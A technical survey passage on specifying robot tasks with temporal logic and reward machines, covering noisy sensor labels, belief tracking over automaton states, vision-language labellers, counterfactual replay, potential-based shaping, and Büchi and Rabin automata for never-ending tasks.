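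Accuracy against a reference formula is meaningful only to the extent that the reference captures what the writer meant. Greenman and colleagues used the sentence "Blue will turn on" to mean F blue, which is true if the light is already on. Some people reasonably wrote ¬blue ∧ F blue, which requires the light to be off at first. The sentence alone does not determine which formula the writer meant. Translating the formula back into English can reveal the difference, if the user reads the result closely.

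### Learning specifications from demonstrations

Someone who cannot write a formula may still be able to show the robot what to do. In specification mining, a program searches for a formula or reward machine that fits recorded behaviour. Manganaris and colleagues consider these formulas and reward machines more expressive and much easier to interpret than a reward stored in a neural network, but the capture-the-flag experiment is a reason to be cautious about how easy they are to interpret. Researchers have tested most of the resulting policies only in very simple environments, though the latest work extends to two-dimensional navigation, simulated walking and driving.

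A more basic limit is that many formulas fit the same demonstrations. Suppose a person guides the robot to the coffee machine and then the office five times, always staying off the wet floor and always passing the same plant. All five runs satisfy F(c ∧ F o), but they also satisfy F o, which is too weak, and a formula that requires a visit to the plant, which is too strong. The runs don't show whether the person avoided the wet floor on purpose. More successful runs may rule out the plant requirement, but they cannot rule out F o, because every successful run satisfies it.

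Examples of bad behaviour can rule out formulas that permit it. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user labels example traces as acceptable or not and, where possible, answers questions in ordinary language. Each label eliminates every candidate LTLf formula inconsistent with it, so the search can start from millions of candidates. For the coffee task, rejecting the trace {c}, {} would remove G ¬w and every other formula that allows the robot to stop at the machine. The method depends on accurate labels, since one wrong answer can eliminate the formula the user wanted.

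### Logic and reward hacking

Manganaris and colleagues present formal specifications as a promising way to obtain policies that conform strictly to intended behaviour. Logic prevents some forms of reward hacking. The robot that earned about 25 points by stepping on and off the coffee machine would gain nothing by doing this under F(c ∧ F o), because a run either satisfies the formula or does not. Two engineers who agree on the labels and apply the definitions correctly must also reach the same verdict on a run, whereas they could disagree about what an English instruction means.

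Writing a requirement as a formula does not guarantee that it captures what the designer wanted. A robot that stands still under G(c → F o) gets a perfect score but brings no coffee, which is effectively reward hacking. The advantage over a hand-written numerical reward is that the designer can use standard tools to look for such loopholes before training begins. However, she can only test for failures that she or her tools can describe using the chosen propositions.

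The coffee formula used so far, F(c ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬w, has a loophole of this kind. The proposition c means "at the coffee machine" and o means "in the office", so a robot can satisfy the formula without picking up a cup. To close the loophole, the designer needs a proposition for "carrying coffee" and a sensor that can detect when the robot is doing so.

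## Linking the formula's symbols to sensor data

On the office grid, the labelling function is a table that lists which propositions hold in each cell, and it contains no errors. A robot with a camera needs a neural network to predict from an image whether w, "on the wet floor", is true. The network's predictions are sometimes wrong, but most methods for learning from temporal logic, and most of the theorems about them, assume that the labels are always correct.

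### One wrong label

Suppose the robot has fetched the coffee and is crossing dry but shiny tiles on the way to the office. The network misclassifies a reflection as water and outputs {w}. The automaton moves to "violated", as it would if the robot had crossed the wet floor. No later label can move it out of that state, so the robot receives no reward when it delivers the coffee.

A false detection of c at the start moves the automaton to "has coffee", and the robot can then collect its reward by walking to the office empty-handed. If w is missed, a real violation goes unrecorded. Missing c does less harm, because the robot can wait at the machine for another chance at detection.

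Small error rates add up quickly. If the detector for w is wrong on 1% of steps, independently each time, the chance of at least one error in a 100-step run is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With three such detectors, for c, o and w, it is about 95%. Reducing the chance for one detector to 1% requires an error rate of about 0.01% per step. Because G ¬w has no time limit, any constant rate of independent false alarms will eventually send the automaton to "violated" with probability 1.

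Some errors are harmless, such as falsely detecting o before the robot has coffee. Parac and Ardon measured how often errors matter in a grid world where the agent visits six objects in a set order of colours. When they flipped each label with probability 0.5%, 2% or 5%, the tracked state went wrong in 15%, 46% and 75% of episodes, respectively.

The theorems about the product MDP still hold, but they now describe the trace that the network outputs. A run can truly fail only if the tracked run fails or at least one label is wrong, so

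Pr(true run fails) ≤ Pr(tracked run fails) + Pr(at least one wrong label).

With a second term of 63%, even a perfect result in the product says little about the real floor.

### Keeping a belief over the automaton's state

One remedy is to treat the automaton's state as hidden. The agent keeps a belief, a probability for each automaton state, and the policy takes this belief as an extra input. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* that learning with uncertain labels is equivalent to solving a partially observable MDP (POMDP), a decision process whose state the agent cannot see directly. Here, that state is the pair of environment state and machine state.

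The simplest update spreads the old belief along the automaton's transitions:

bₜ(q′) = Σ bₜ₋₁(q) · P(ℓ), summed over all q and ℓ with δ(q, ℓ) = q′,

where P(ℓ) is the probability that the current label is ℓ. Parac and colleagues work through a case in which 2 of the 108 cells have a coffee machine and the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not a machine is there. True detections then have probability 0.99 × 2/108 ≈ 0.018 and false ones 0.01 × 106/108 ≈ 0.010. When the sensor fires, the chance that the robot really is at a machine is therefore only about 65%. The belief becomes roughly 0.65 for "has coffee" and 0.35 for "start", whereas ordinary tracking would have moved to "has coffee" outright.

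This update treats every reading as independent evidence, which is a serious flaw. If the robot pushes against a wall and stays in the coffee cell, two more identical readings raise the belief from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96, although the robot has learned nothing new. The update also cannot lower the probability of a state with no exit. If a reflection puts a probability of 0.3 on "violated", later images cannot lower it, even if they clearly show a dry floor.

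Li and colleagues compared three ways of tracking the state. The first takes the most likely label at each step and follows a single state. The second is the independent update above. The third trains a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier inputs, to output the belief directly from the whole history, so that it can learn which errors go together. They tested all three on four tasks, and the agents behaved quite differently on three of them:

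| Task | Single best guess | Independent updates | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig up gold and take it to a depot | Digs up nearby pyrite, which is worthless, and leaves | Digs in the same spots again and again | Digs in several places |
| Fetch a package without running a red light | Reverses through the crossing, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Finish the chores in a kitchen and leave | Does the chores | Wanders about outside the kitchen | Does the chores |

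The camera faces forwards, so an agent that reverses through the crossing cannot see the light. The light is red less than half the time, so the best single guess is always "no violation". In the kitchen task, each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already. The independent update applies that chance again at every step. After t steps outside the kitchen, it gives a probability of 1 − (2/3)ᵗ that the chore has been done at some point, so the agent soon has no reason to go in.

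On the fourth task, where a robot car must touch a pillar of a named colour, all three worked. The recurrent tracker performed almost as well as an agent with true labels on every task. Agents with a memory but no reward machine made little progress.

However, the recurrent tracker needs a lot of correctly labelled data during training. For each of the three larger tasks, Li and colleagues collected 2,000 episodes labelled with the true propositions and machine states, and the training rewards also came from true labels. Each tracker is specific to one machine, so a new formula needs a new tracker.

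If the belief is exact, the agent still optimises the right objective, because the best policy for the POMDP maximises the true expected reward. Li and colleagues proved that when the agent can observe the full state of its environment, access to the true labels would not change the optimal behaviour, since the history already determines them. In a partially observable environment, access to the labels can change the optimal behaviour, and the highest achievable satisfaction probability may be lower without them. For example, a robot that cannot see the light may do worse than one with a reliable signal of its colour. There is also no guarantee that a trained network will output the exact belief. Even with an ideal detector, only the recurrent method of the three can represent the exact belief in every partially observable environment.

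A robot can instead keep a belief about the map. *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (2025) assigns label probabilities to each location and revises them from sensor data as the robot moves. If the robot looks at a shiny tile a second time, it revises the probabilities for that tile and need not count the second look as another chance that it has stepped in water. The method assumes that, under the initial belief, at least one policy has a non-zero probability of satisfying the formula. Keeping separate probabilities for every location also becomes impractical when the state is a camera image.

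### Vision-language models as labellers

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can supply labels without being trained for the task. Li and colleagues tried GPT-4o, since superseded, on the traffic-light task, where it tracked the machine's state nearly as well as a network trained on true labels. They tested it on recorded runs and did not train a policy with it.

Parac and Ardon trained policies this way, using the open-weight model Gemma 4. They asked it about one proposition at a time, such as "Is the drawer open?", and trained a small network to reproduce its answers, because querying the large model at every step would be too slow. On simple grid images, the labels were 99.6% accurate. On images of a robot arm, accuracy was 99.3% for "the cube is in the drawer", 74.6% for "the drawer is open" and 59.0% for "the window is fully open". Always answering "no" to the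 window question would have scored 64%, because the window was fully open in 36% of frames.

Their belief update corrects for some of these errors. It uses the labeller's measured rates of true and false detections, together with a prior that specifies which labels can occur in each machine state. In the grid world, for instance, every object has both a colour and a shape. If the task is to reach a red object and the labeller reports "red" with no shape, the belief stays 94% on "not there yet". If it reports "red" and "circle", the belief moves 84% of the way to "done". The machines also encode physical facts, such as that a locked drawer cannot open, so a single false "drawer open" cannot complete the task. The success rates for the robot arm show how much this helped:

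| Task | Single best guess | Independent updates | Updates with prior | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
| Close and lock both | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 84% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 53% | 44% | 73% | 72% |

Only the second task requires the labeller to recognise a closed drawer and window. But a different learning algorithm reached 92% on that task with the same labeller, so bad labels do not fully explain the low score.

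Parac and Ardon tested agents that had to visit red, green and blue triangles in order. The agents always succeeded when the reward machine tracked their progress, but only 14% of the time when the vision-language model had to judge from the images whether the whole task was complete.

None of this gives a formal bound on failure. The detection rates come from comparing the model's answers with true labels on sample runs, so the method still needs some labelled data, and the rates may change in a building with different floors. Overestimating the error rate can also make agents fail. In the grid world with 5% of labels flipped, agents succeeded 52% of the time when the update used the correct rate, and never when it assumed 10%. Assuming half the true rate did no harm.

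### Training the labeller from rewards

Sometimes the designer has the formula but no labelled images. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, train the labeller from the rewards the agent receives. The labeller is a neural network that turns each image into a probability for each symbol, and the known machine turns those probabilities into a belief over its states, much as in the update above. The predicted reward is the sum of the states' rewards, each weighted by the state's probability. Every step is differentiable, so training can adjust the network until the predicted rewards match the real ones. Meanwhile, the agent learns its policy using the current belief, and its new experience provides more training data for the labeller.

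In the coffee task, a reward for entering the "has coffee" state indicates that the image at that moment showed the coffee machine. If the only reward comes at delivery, a failed run gives the labeller almost no information, and a successful one gives little information about which earlier image mattered. Umili and colleagues therefore used rewards that rise as the state machine gets closer to its accepting state. Something still has to compute those rewards correctly, and in their experiments a simulator with access to the true symbols did so.

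The experiments used a small grid world inspired by Minecraft, where the agent saw either its coordinates or an image. It earned more reward than agents with recurrent networks and almost as much as agents given the true labels, especially when it saw coordinates.

A labeller can predict every reward correctly and still assign the wrong meanings to the formula's symbols. Suppose the formula forbids both wet floor and broken glass. A network that swaps the two still predicts reward correctly, and the robot behaves well. If the next formula forbids only wet floor, the robot will avoid the glass and cross the wet floor. Umili and colleagues call such mistakes reasoning shortcuts, and wrote an algorithm that finds the ones no amount of data could remove. Five symbols can be mapped to one another in 3,125 ways. On average, 27 of these mappings were consistent with tasks that only involved visiting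 places, compared with 6 for tasks that also had places to avoid. The search took less than a second per task, so a designer could run it before training.

If the labeller learns the symbols' intended meanings, the system becomes an ordinary reward machine and the usual guarantees apply again. However, perfect reward prediction does not prove that the labeller has learned those meanings.

Training on many formulas can help. In the example above, a formula that forbids only wet floor would expose the swap. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) train one labeller alongside a policy that follows many instructions. The agent receives only 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 otherwise. Such sparse rewards cause trouble with a single task, but the variety of tasks made up for this, and performance was close to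 that with true labels. The method assumes that exactly one symbol is true at each step, although a designer can meet this condition by giving each combination of propositions its own symbol.

### Learning the machine as well

Parac and colleagues address the case where the machine must be learned from noisy sensors whose error rates are known. Their program, Prob-IRM, samples several possible label sequences from each noisy run. It then searches for a small machine that fits most of them, with a penalty for each sequence left unexplained. If the machine's final belief too often fails to match how episodes ended, the program learns a new machine. Each episode's success or failure must be known for certain.

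In the main office-grid tests, only the sensors for the first items the robot needed were noisy. Prob-IRM matched hand-written machines when detections were 90% reliable. At 80%, it still managed the coffee task but became less dependable when the robot had to visit four places in order. With five places, its performance dropped sharply. Longer tasks produce fewer error-free runs, so the program has less to learn from.

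When all the sensors for the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine did better than the hand-written one. The hand-written machine could go directly from "start" to "delivered" if coffee and office appeared together, so a little probability moved to "delivered" at every step, which ended episodes too early. A designer who knows that the two places are separate could delete that transition.

Prob-IRM tolerates noise but loses a guarantee of the method it builds on, which provably reaches a correct machine after finitely many revisions if the labels are perfect. Because Prob-IRM may ignore some examples, it can alternate between two wrong machines forever, even with perfect labels. Parac and colleagues constructed such a case but think it is unlikely in practice.

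*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) presents a method that learns both the machine and the meanings of the symbols. It replaces the machine's transitions and rewards with tables of adjustable numbers and trains these together with the labeller, again by predicting rewards. A temperature setting can push each row of the tables towards a single choice, making the result resemble an ordinary finite-state machine. On the same Minecraft-like tasks, agents using this method generally earned more reward than agents with recurrent networks. The gap was widest when the task included places to avoid, perhaps because each violation brought an immediate penalty. Allowing 30 states instead of 5 made little difference, but Dewidar and Umili gave the program the true number of symbols, which a designer would often not know.

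With this last method, there is no specification whose satisfaction could be guaranteed. The machine summarises the reward the agent received, including any mistakes, and the learned symbols have no names. A designer who wants to add G ¬w must first work out which symbol, if any, stands for the wet floor.

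## Rewards for tasks that end: reward machines

When a task has an end, such as a single coffee delivery, a designer can turn its automaton into a reward machine by attaching a numerical reward to each transition. The learning algorithm can then use the machine's structure as well as its rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that someone has to program the reward function anyway, so there is little reason to hide its workings from the learner.

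### The coffee task as a reward machine

A reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, T, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩. U is a finite set of states, u₀ is the starting state, and T is a set of terminal states, which end the episode. When the machine is in state u and reads the label ℓ, it moves to δᵤ(u, ℓ) and outputs the reward δᵣ(u, ℓ). For the coffee task, U contains "start" and "has coffee", and T contains "delivered" and "violated". Each cell below gives the next state and the reward:

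| Current state | reads {} | reads {c} | reads {o} | reads {w} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | start, 0 | has coffee, 0 | start, 0 | violated, 0 |
| has coffee | has coffee, 0 | has coffee, 0 | delivered, 1 | violated, 0 |

Toro Icarte and colleagues call this a simple reward machine. In their general version, each state outputs a reward function r(s, a, s′), so the designer can also, for example, penalize the robot for using energy. A general machine with one state can express any Markov reward. T can be empty if the task never ends.

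The designer can write the table by hand or generate it from formulas. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho and colleagues start from a list of formulas, each with its own reward. They translate each formula into a finite automaton, run the automata in parallel, and at each step add up the rewards of those in an accepting state. This causes a problem for one-off tasks, because F(c ∧ F o) remains true after the delivery and a robot that waits in the office would receive the reward again at every step. The designer has to end the episode at delivery or add a clause so that the formula holds only once.

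The combined machine can also become very large. Ten formulas with four-state automata can produce a machine with 4¹⁰ (about a million) states, and the size of a single automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of its formula. Camacho and colleagues note that translation tools work well in practice despite this worst case.

### Replaying each step from every machine state

Ordinary Q-learning works on the product MDP, where the observation includes the machine's state, but it is slow because the robot learns nothing about what to do after finding coffee from what it does before.

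Toro Icarte and colleagues fix this with counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After each real step, CRM works out what the machine would have done from each of its other states and learns from those imagined steps too. Suppose the robot has no coffee and wanders down from (4, 5) into the office at (4, 4). The label is {o}, and the step yields two experiences:

- From "start", the reward is 0 and the machine stays in "start", so the robot has made no progress.
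- From "has coffee", the reward is 1 and the task is done.

If every entry begins at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9, the value of moving down from ((4, 5), has coffee) rises to 0.5, although the robot has never fetched any coffee. The next time it moves from (4, 6) to (4, 5), the value of that move in "has coffee" rises to 0.225, which is half of 0.9 × 0.5. By the time the robot finds the coffee machine, it may already have learned the way to the office.

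The imagined steps are accurate because "down" moves the robot in the same way whatever state the machine is in. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that Q-learning with CRM still converges to an optimal policy if the robot keeps trying every action everywhere. CRM needs an algorithm that can learn from actions its current policy did not choose, such as Q-learning or DQN, so it can't be used with PPO.

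Camacho, Varley and colleagues (2020) point out in *Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines* that CRM is most useful when the robot can be in the same place at different stages of the task. If the robot's camera shows whether it is holding a cup, an empty gripper never occurs together with "has coffee", so replaying steps from that combination is of little use.

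An earlier version of the idea, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), gives each machine state its own Q-function. QRM and CRM are identical when Q-values are stored in tables, but with neural networks, QRM trains several small networks and CRM trains one that covers all the states. In one test the two performed about equally well, but CRM needed layers of 1,024 units, while QRM used layers of 64.

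### A sub-policy for each transition

Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) splits the task into transitions between machine states, such as from "start" to "has coffee". It trains one sub-policy for each transition, and each sub-policy gets a bonus for causing its transition. A higher-level policy chooses which sub-policy to run next. If the robot has to bring both coffee and mail, the higher-level policy can learn to send it first to whichever is closer.

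HRM often learns quickly because every sub-policy has a nearby goal. But each sub-policy ignores what comes after its goal. If one coffee machine is three steps away and another is five steps away but right beside the office, the sub-policy for fetching coffee goes to the nearer machine, even if that makes the whole trip longer. HRM can therefore settle on a worse policy than CRM, even in the tabular case.

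### Shaping the reward

The robot still receives nothing until it delivers the coffee. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards, and a careless choice can cause the kind of loop described earlier, where the robot steps on and off the coffee machine. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one form of shaping is safe. The designer assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to each state and replaces the reward r with

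r′ = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

This change does not alter which policies are optimal.

Camacho and colleagues compute the potentials from the reward machine alone, as if the robot could choose any label it liked at each step. The value of a machine state is then

v(u) = max over ℓ of [δᵣ(u, ℓ) + γ v(δᵤ(u, ℓ))],

with v = 0 for terminal states. Let γ = 0.9. From "has coffee", the best label is {o}, which earns 1 immediately, so v(has coffee) = 1. From "start", the best label is {c}, so v(start) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

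The natural choice is Φ = v. Each step without coffee then costs 0.09, because 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09, and each step spent carrying the coffee around costs 0.1. Making progress costs nothing. However, both *LTL and Beyond* and the 2020 paper by Toro Icarte and colleagues use Φ = −v, which reverses the sign of every shaping term:

| Step | Total reward with Φ = v | Total reward with Φ = −v |
|---|---|---|
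| Wait in "start" | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Fetch coffee | 0 | 0 |
| Wait in "has coffee" | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Deliver | 0 | 2 |
| Enter the wet floor from "start" | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Enter the wet floor from "has coffee" | −1 | 1 |

With the published sign, the robot earns a reward for stepping on the wet floor. This does not change the optimal policy, because every run gains the same 0.9 from shaping. The discounted shaping terms cancel over a whole run except for −Φ(start), which is 0.9. A robot that steps onto the wet floor at once collects 0.9 and the episode ends. One that wanders forever without coffee collects 0.09 per step, which also adds up to 0.9 after discounting. A run that delivers the coffee earns its usual discounted reward in addition to the 0.9.

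Toro Icarte and colleagues explain the minus sign by saying that the robot earns more for waiting with coffee (0.1) than without it (0.09), which encourages it to fetch some. But the robot gives up 0.09 on the step when it fetches the coffee, and the extra 0.01 on each later step is worth exactly 0.09 in total, so over a full run the shaping terms give no net advantage to fetching or waiting.

The sign can still affect how fast the robot learns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) shows that shaping has the same effect on Q-learning as adding each state's potential to its initial values. If the table begins at 0, Φ = v makes "has coffee" look better than "start" at first, and Φ = −v makes it look worse. In the 2020 grid experiments, however, every entry began at 2, more than the robot could ever earn. Subtracting v lowered the entries to about 1, much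 closer to the highest possible return, which may be why shaping helped there. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a thesis that tried both signs, found that the positive one also works and gives rewards that are easier to interpret.

### The early experiments

In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues tested QRM on four tasks in the office grid. Over 30 runs, it learned optimal policies for all four, while hierarchical methods converged to slower routes and ordinary Q-learning had not found the best policies after 50,000 steps. The results were similar on ten crafting tasks in a grid world based on Minecraft. The deep version of QRM also outperformed the alternatives in the "water world", where the agent has to touch moving balls in a given order.

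The 2020 experiments added a simulated two-legged robot called HalfCheetah, which had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points. It completed about nine laps with CRM and about six with HRM, because the HRM sub-policies ran to each point at full speed and overshot. Without CRM, the underlying algorithm was no better than random after 30 million steps.

In another task, the robot had to pass a series of points and received its main reward only at the last one. HRM reached the last point in under 90 steps. CRM reached it in 120 steps on some runs but was unreliable. CRM helps when the robot completes one stage by accident while attempting another, but a robot that has never reached the last point can't learn from such accidents.

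Both methods save experience at the price of computing time, since they make several updates for each real step:

| Average training time | Machine state only | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office grid, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Crafting grid, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
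| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |

This is a good trade for a physical robot, whose steps are slow and expensive, but less obviously so in a fast simulator.

The evidence on shaping is mixed. It sped up CRM and Q-learning in the grid worlds but did not help in the water world, where it made every method worse in the 2020 multi-task tests. Shaping helped a great deal when Camacho and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to stack and sort blocks from camera images. The arm needed about 1,500 training batches to reach an acceptable success rate with shaping alone, and 200 with shaping and the machine's state combined.

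Stage length is one likely reason. A single "pick" or "place" action could complete a stage of the block tasks, so the agent could tell at once from the shaped reward whether the action was right. In the water world a stage takes many steps, and the shaped reward is the same whichever way the agent moves. The block experiments also used positive potentials, so they do not separate the two explanations.

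In the block tasks, giving the agent the machine's state as an input helped even though the images already contained the same information. Without it, the agent confused situations that required picking with those that required placing, although a network of the same type could easily learn to distinguish the stages using the images.

### Learning the machine from experience

If nobody has written the machine, a program can look for one that explains the rewards the agent has received. Suppose the robot has completed two runs:

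- {}, {c}, {}, {}, {o}, with a reward of 1 at the end
- {}, {}, {o}, with no reward

A machine with one state cannot fit both, because it would have to output both 1 and 0 for {o}. The program therefore tries two states. It may find the right machine, which changes state on c, but another two-state machine also fits. That machine does not react to c and switches state at every empty label. The run {}, {o} would reveal the error, because the machine predicts a reward of 1 but the robot receives 0.

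Many methods train the agent with the smallest reward machine that fits the data so far. When a reward contradicts the machine, the program adds that run to the data and searches again. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) cites earlier methods that ask queries, others based on hidden Markov models, and one that learns the machine from partial observations of a policy.

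Camacho and colleagues built their block-stacking machines from demonstrations instead. Their program records which propositions hold at each moment, treats each distinct combination as a machine state, and connects combinations that follow one another. This simple method works only if the current propositions are enough to determine how far the task has progressed. It would fail on the coffee task with c, o and w, because a corridor cell has the same empty label before and after the agent gets the coffee.

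A learned machine can also serve as memory when the agent cannot see everything. Toro Icarte and colleagues call a machine "perfect" if its state and the current observation predict the next observation and reward as well as the whole history does. An optimal policy that uses a perfect machine is optimal for the original problem. They proved in 2019 that such a machine exists, for some choice of labels, whenever the agent has only finitely many possible beliefs about the hidden state. The proof does not show how large the machine is or which labels it needs.

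### Counters, stacks and noisy rewards

Like other finite automata, a reward machine cannot check that there are as many deliveries as pickups. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters that the machine can raise, lower and compare with zero. This task needs only one counter, which goes up by 1 at each pickup and down by 1 at each delivery. The machine gives the reward when the counter returns to zero.

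Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, add a stack to reward machines. A stack is a memory in which the machine can read and remove only the most recent item. Suppose the robot may visit rooms in any order, but must then press a button and return through the same rooms in reverse. The machine adds each room to the stack on the way out and removes it on the way back.

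This extra power makes learning harder. If a counter or stack can grow without limit, the product with the environment has infinitely many states, and a Q-learning table can no longer list them all. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also study policies that use only the top k items of the stack. This makes the number of possible inputs finite, but the policy may lack necessary information.

Another extension handles rewards that vary at random. In a mining task, the reward for gold might be about 1 but vary slightly each time, while an ordinary reward machine outputs the same number on every such transition. A program that fits the rewards exactly would treat this noise as differences in the task and keep adding states. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) addresses this by letting a transition output a probability distribution over rewards.

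### Graded rewards within a stage

Neither these additions nor shaping from the machine indicates whether the robot is getting closer to its current goal. With shaping, every step in "start" carries a penalty of 0.09, whether the robot walks towards the coffee or away from it. *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) adds distance information so that the machine can reward the robot for getting closer.

Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, build the grading into the logic. Each atomic proposition has a value between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "not" subtracts the value from 1, "eventually" takes the highest value over time, and "always" takes the lowest. For a cart balancing a pole, they define

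balanced = (0.209 − |angle|) / 0.209,

or 0 if the pole tilts further than 0.209 radians. If the worst tilt so far is 0.1 radians, G balanced has a value of about 0.52, and it stays there even when the pole is upright again.

Their software turns such a formula into a reward monitor, a finite-state machine with registers that store running maximums and minimums. At every step, the monitor outputs the formula's current value as the reward. Its number of states and transitions grows linearly with the size of the formula, much more slowly than an ordinary automaton's can in the worst case. If the robot violates a safety formula, the monitor replaces all further rewards with a fixed value of zero or less, so the robot cannot make up for the violation by doing well elsewhere.

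They compared graded rewards with true-or-false rewards and with hand-written ones in 12 standard simulated environments. Six of the results, as average task completion, were:

| Environment | Hand-written | True or false | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a jointed arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
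| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |

Graded rewards beat true-or-false rewards in 11 of the 12 environments, though often by only a point or two. Hand-written rewards did best in nine of them. Adalat and Belardinelli limited their formulas to what the agent could observe, whereas some of the hand-written rewards used additional information. They found that distance is a poor guide in grid worlds because it ignores obstacles. The scores are averages over all of training, so they reflect both how fast the agent learned and how good its final policy was. In the pole-balancing task, the completion score uses the same quantities as the graded reward, which gives graded rewards an advantage over true-or-false ones.

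Graded rewards also lack the guarantee that potentials provide. Suppose o has the value 0.9 in the cell next to the office, and the episode ends with a reward of 1 when the robot enters. With γ = 0.9, a robot that stops outside the door receives 0.9 per step, for a discounted total of 9, which is more than the 1 it would receive for going in. To prevent this, the designer would have to let the episode continue after delivery or reward only improvements.

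Another problem is that the product MDP that Adalat and Belardinelli define includes the monitor's state but not its registers, so the policy cannot observe the register values. Two robots in the same cell and the same monitor state can receive different rewards for the same move because one of them came closer to the goal earlier. Adding the registers to the observation would restore the Markov property, but the product would then have many more states, or infinitely many if the values are continuous.

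### The need for labels

Some of these methods amplify labelling mistakes. If a detector wrongly outputs {o} in a corridor, CRM records a reward of 1 for entering that cell with coffee, even if the robot had no coffee at the time. Shaping can at least account for uncertainty, as in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), which weights the potential of each machine state by the agent's belief that the machine is in that state.

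Even if a labelling function makes no errors, somebody has to write one for each new environment and task. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, remove this step by putting conditions on the observation directly into the machine. On the office grid, the transition from "start" to "has coffee" would carry the condition x = 3 ∧ y = 6 instead of c. Their agents did as well as agents with ordinary reward machines and better than agents using standard reinforcement learning. Such conditions are easy to write when the robot observes its coordinates, but not when it has only a camera.

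## Rewards for tasks that never end: Büchi automata

A patrol has no last step at which the robot could collect its reward. Suppose the robot must keep going between the coffee machine and the office forever, without ever entering the wet floor:

GF c ∧ GF o ∧ G ¬w

An automaton with four states can track this task. It counts a lap each time the robot reaches the office after visiting the coffee machine:

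| Current state | reads {} | reads {c} | reads {o} | reads {w} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| needs coffee | needs coffee | needs office | needs coffee | violated |
| needs office | needs office | needs office | lap done | violated |
| lap done | needs coffee | needs office | needs coffee | violated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

"Lap done" is the only accepting state, so the automaton accepts a run if the robot never stops completing laps. The length of a lap does not matter. The shortest lap on the grid takes six steps, but a robot that takes one more step on each lap than on the last also satisfies the formula. Manganaris and colleagues draw a similar automaton for a robot that has to keep visiting two offices.

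Giving a reward of 1 each time the automaton reaches an accepting state has two problems. Some formulas have no deterministic Büchi automaton, and even when one exists, the policy with the highest return may be likely to fail the task.

### Rewards from Rabin automata

FG o has no deterministic Büchi automaton, but like every LTL formula, it has a deterministic Rabin automaton. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs of sets (B, G) and accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits B only finitely often and G infinitely often. FG o needs only one pair, with "outside" in B and "in the office" in G.

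In 2014 Sadigh and colleagues turned each pair into a reward function, with a penalty for visiting B and a bonus for visiting G. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, one of these reward functions will lead the agent to such a policy, provided the penalty is large enough and γ is close enough to 1. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives a counterexample with four cells.

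The cells form a square, and the robot starts in one corner. It may settle in either of the two neighbouring cells but must never enter the cell diagonally opposite. "Rest" keeps the robot where it is, and "go" moves it to one of the two adjacent cells at random. The robot can satisfy the formula with certainty by going once and then resting. However, each Rabin pair rewards settling in only one of the two permitted cells. If the robot lands in the other one, resting there earns no reward, so it goes again and may enter the forbidden cell. If "go" is equally likely to pick either direction, both reward functions lead to policies that succeed only two-thirds of the time.

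According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, one reason to use limit-deterministic Büchi automata (LDBAs) instead of Rabin automata is that Rabin acceptance is difficult to turn into a reward.

### Letting the agent guess

An LDBA for FG o has three states. It begins in "waiting", where it ignores every label. At any step it may jump to "committed", its accepting state, without reading a label. It stays there as long as the robot is in the office, and moves permanently to "failed" if the robot leaves.

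The jump is a guess that the robot will stay in the office from now on. In the product MDP, it becomes an extra action that changes the automaton's state but leaves the robot where it is. The agent learns when to jump the same way it learns when to turn left. If it jumps too early, the run counts as a failure even if the robot settles in the office later. Bad guesses can make a policy look worse than it is, but they can't make it look better.

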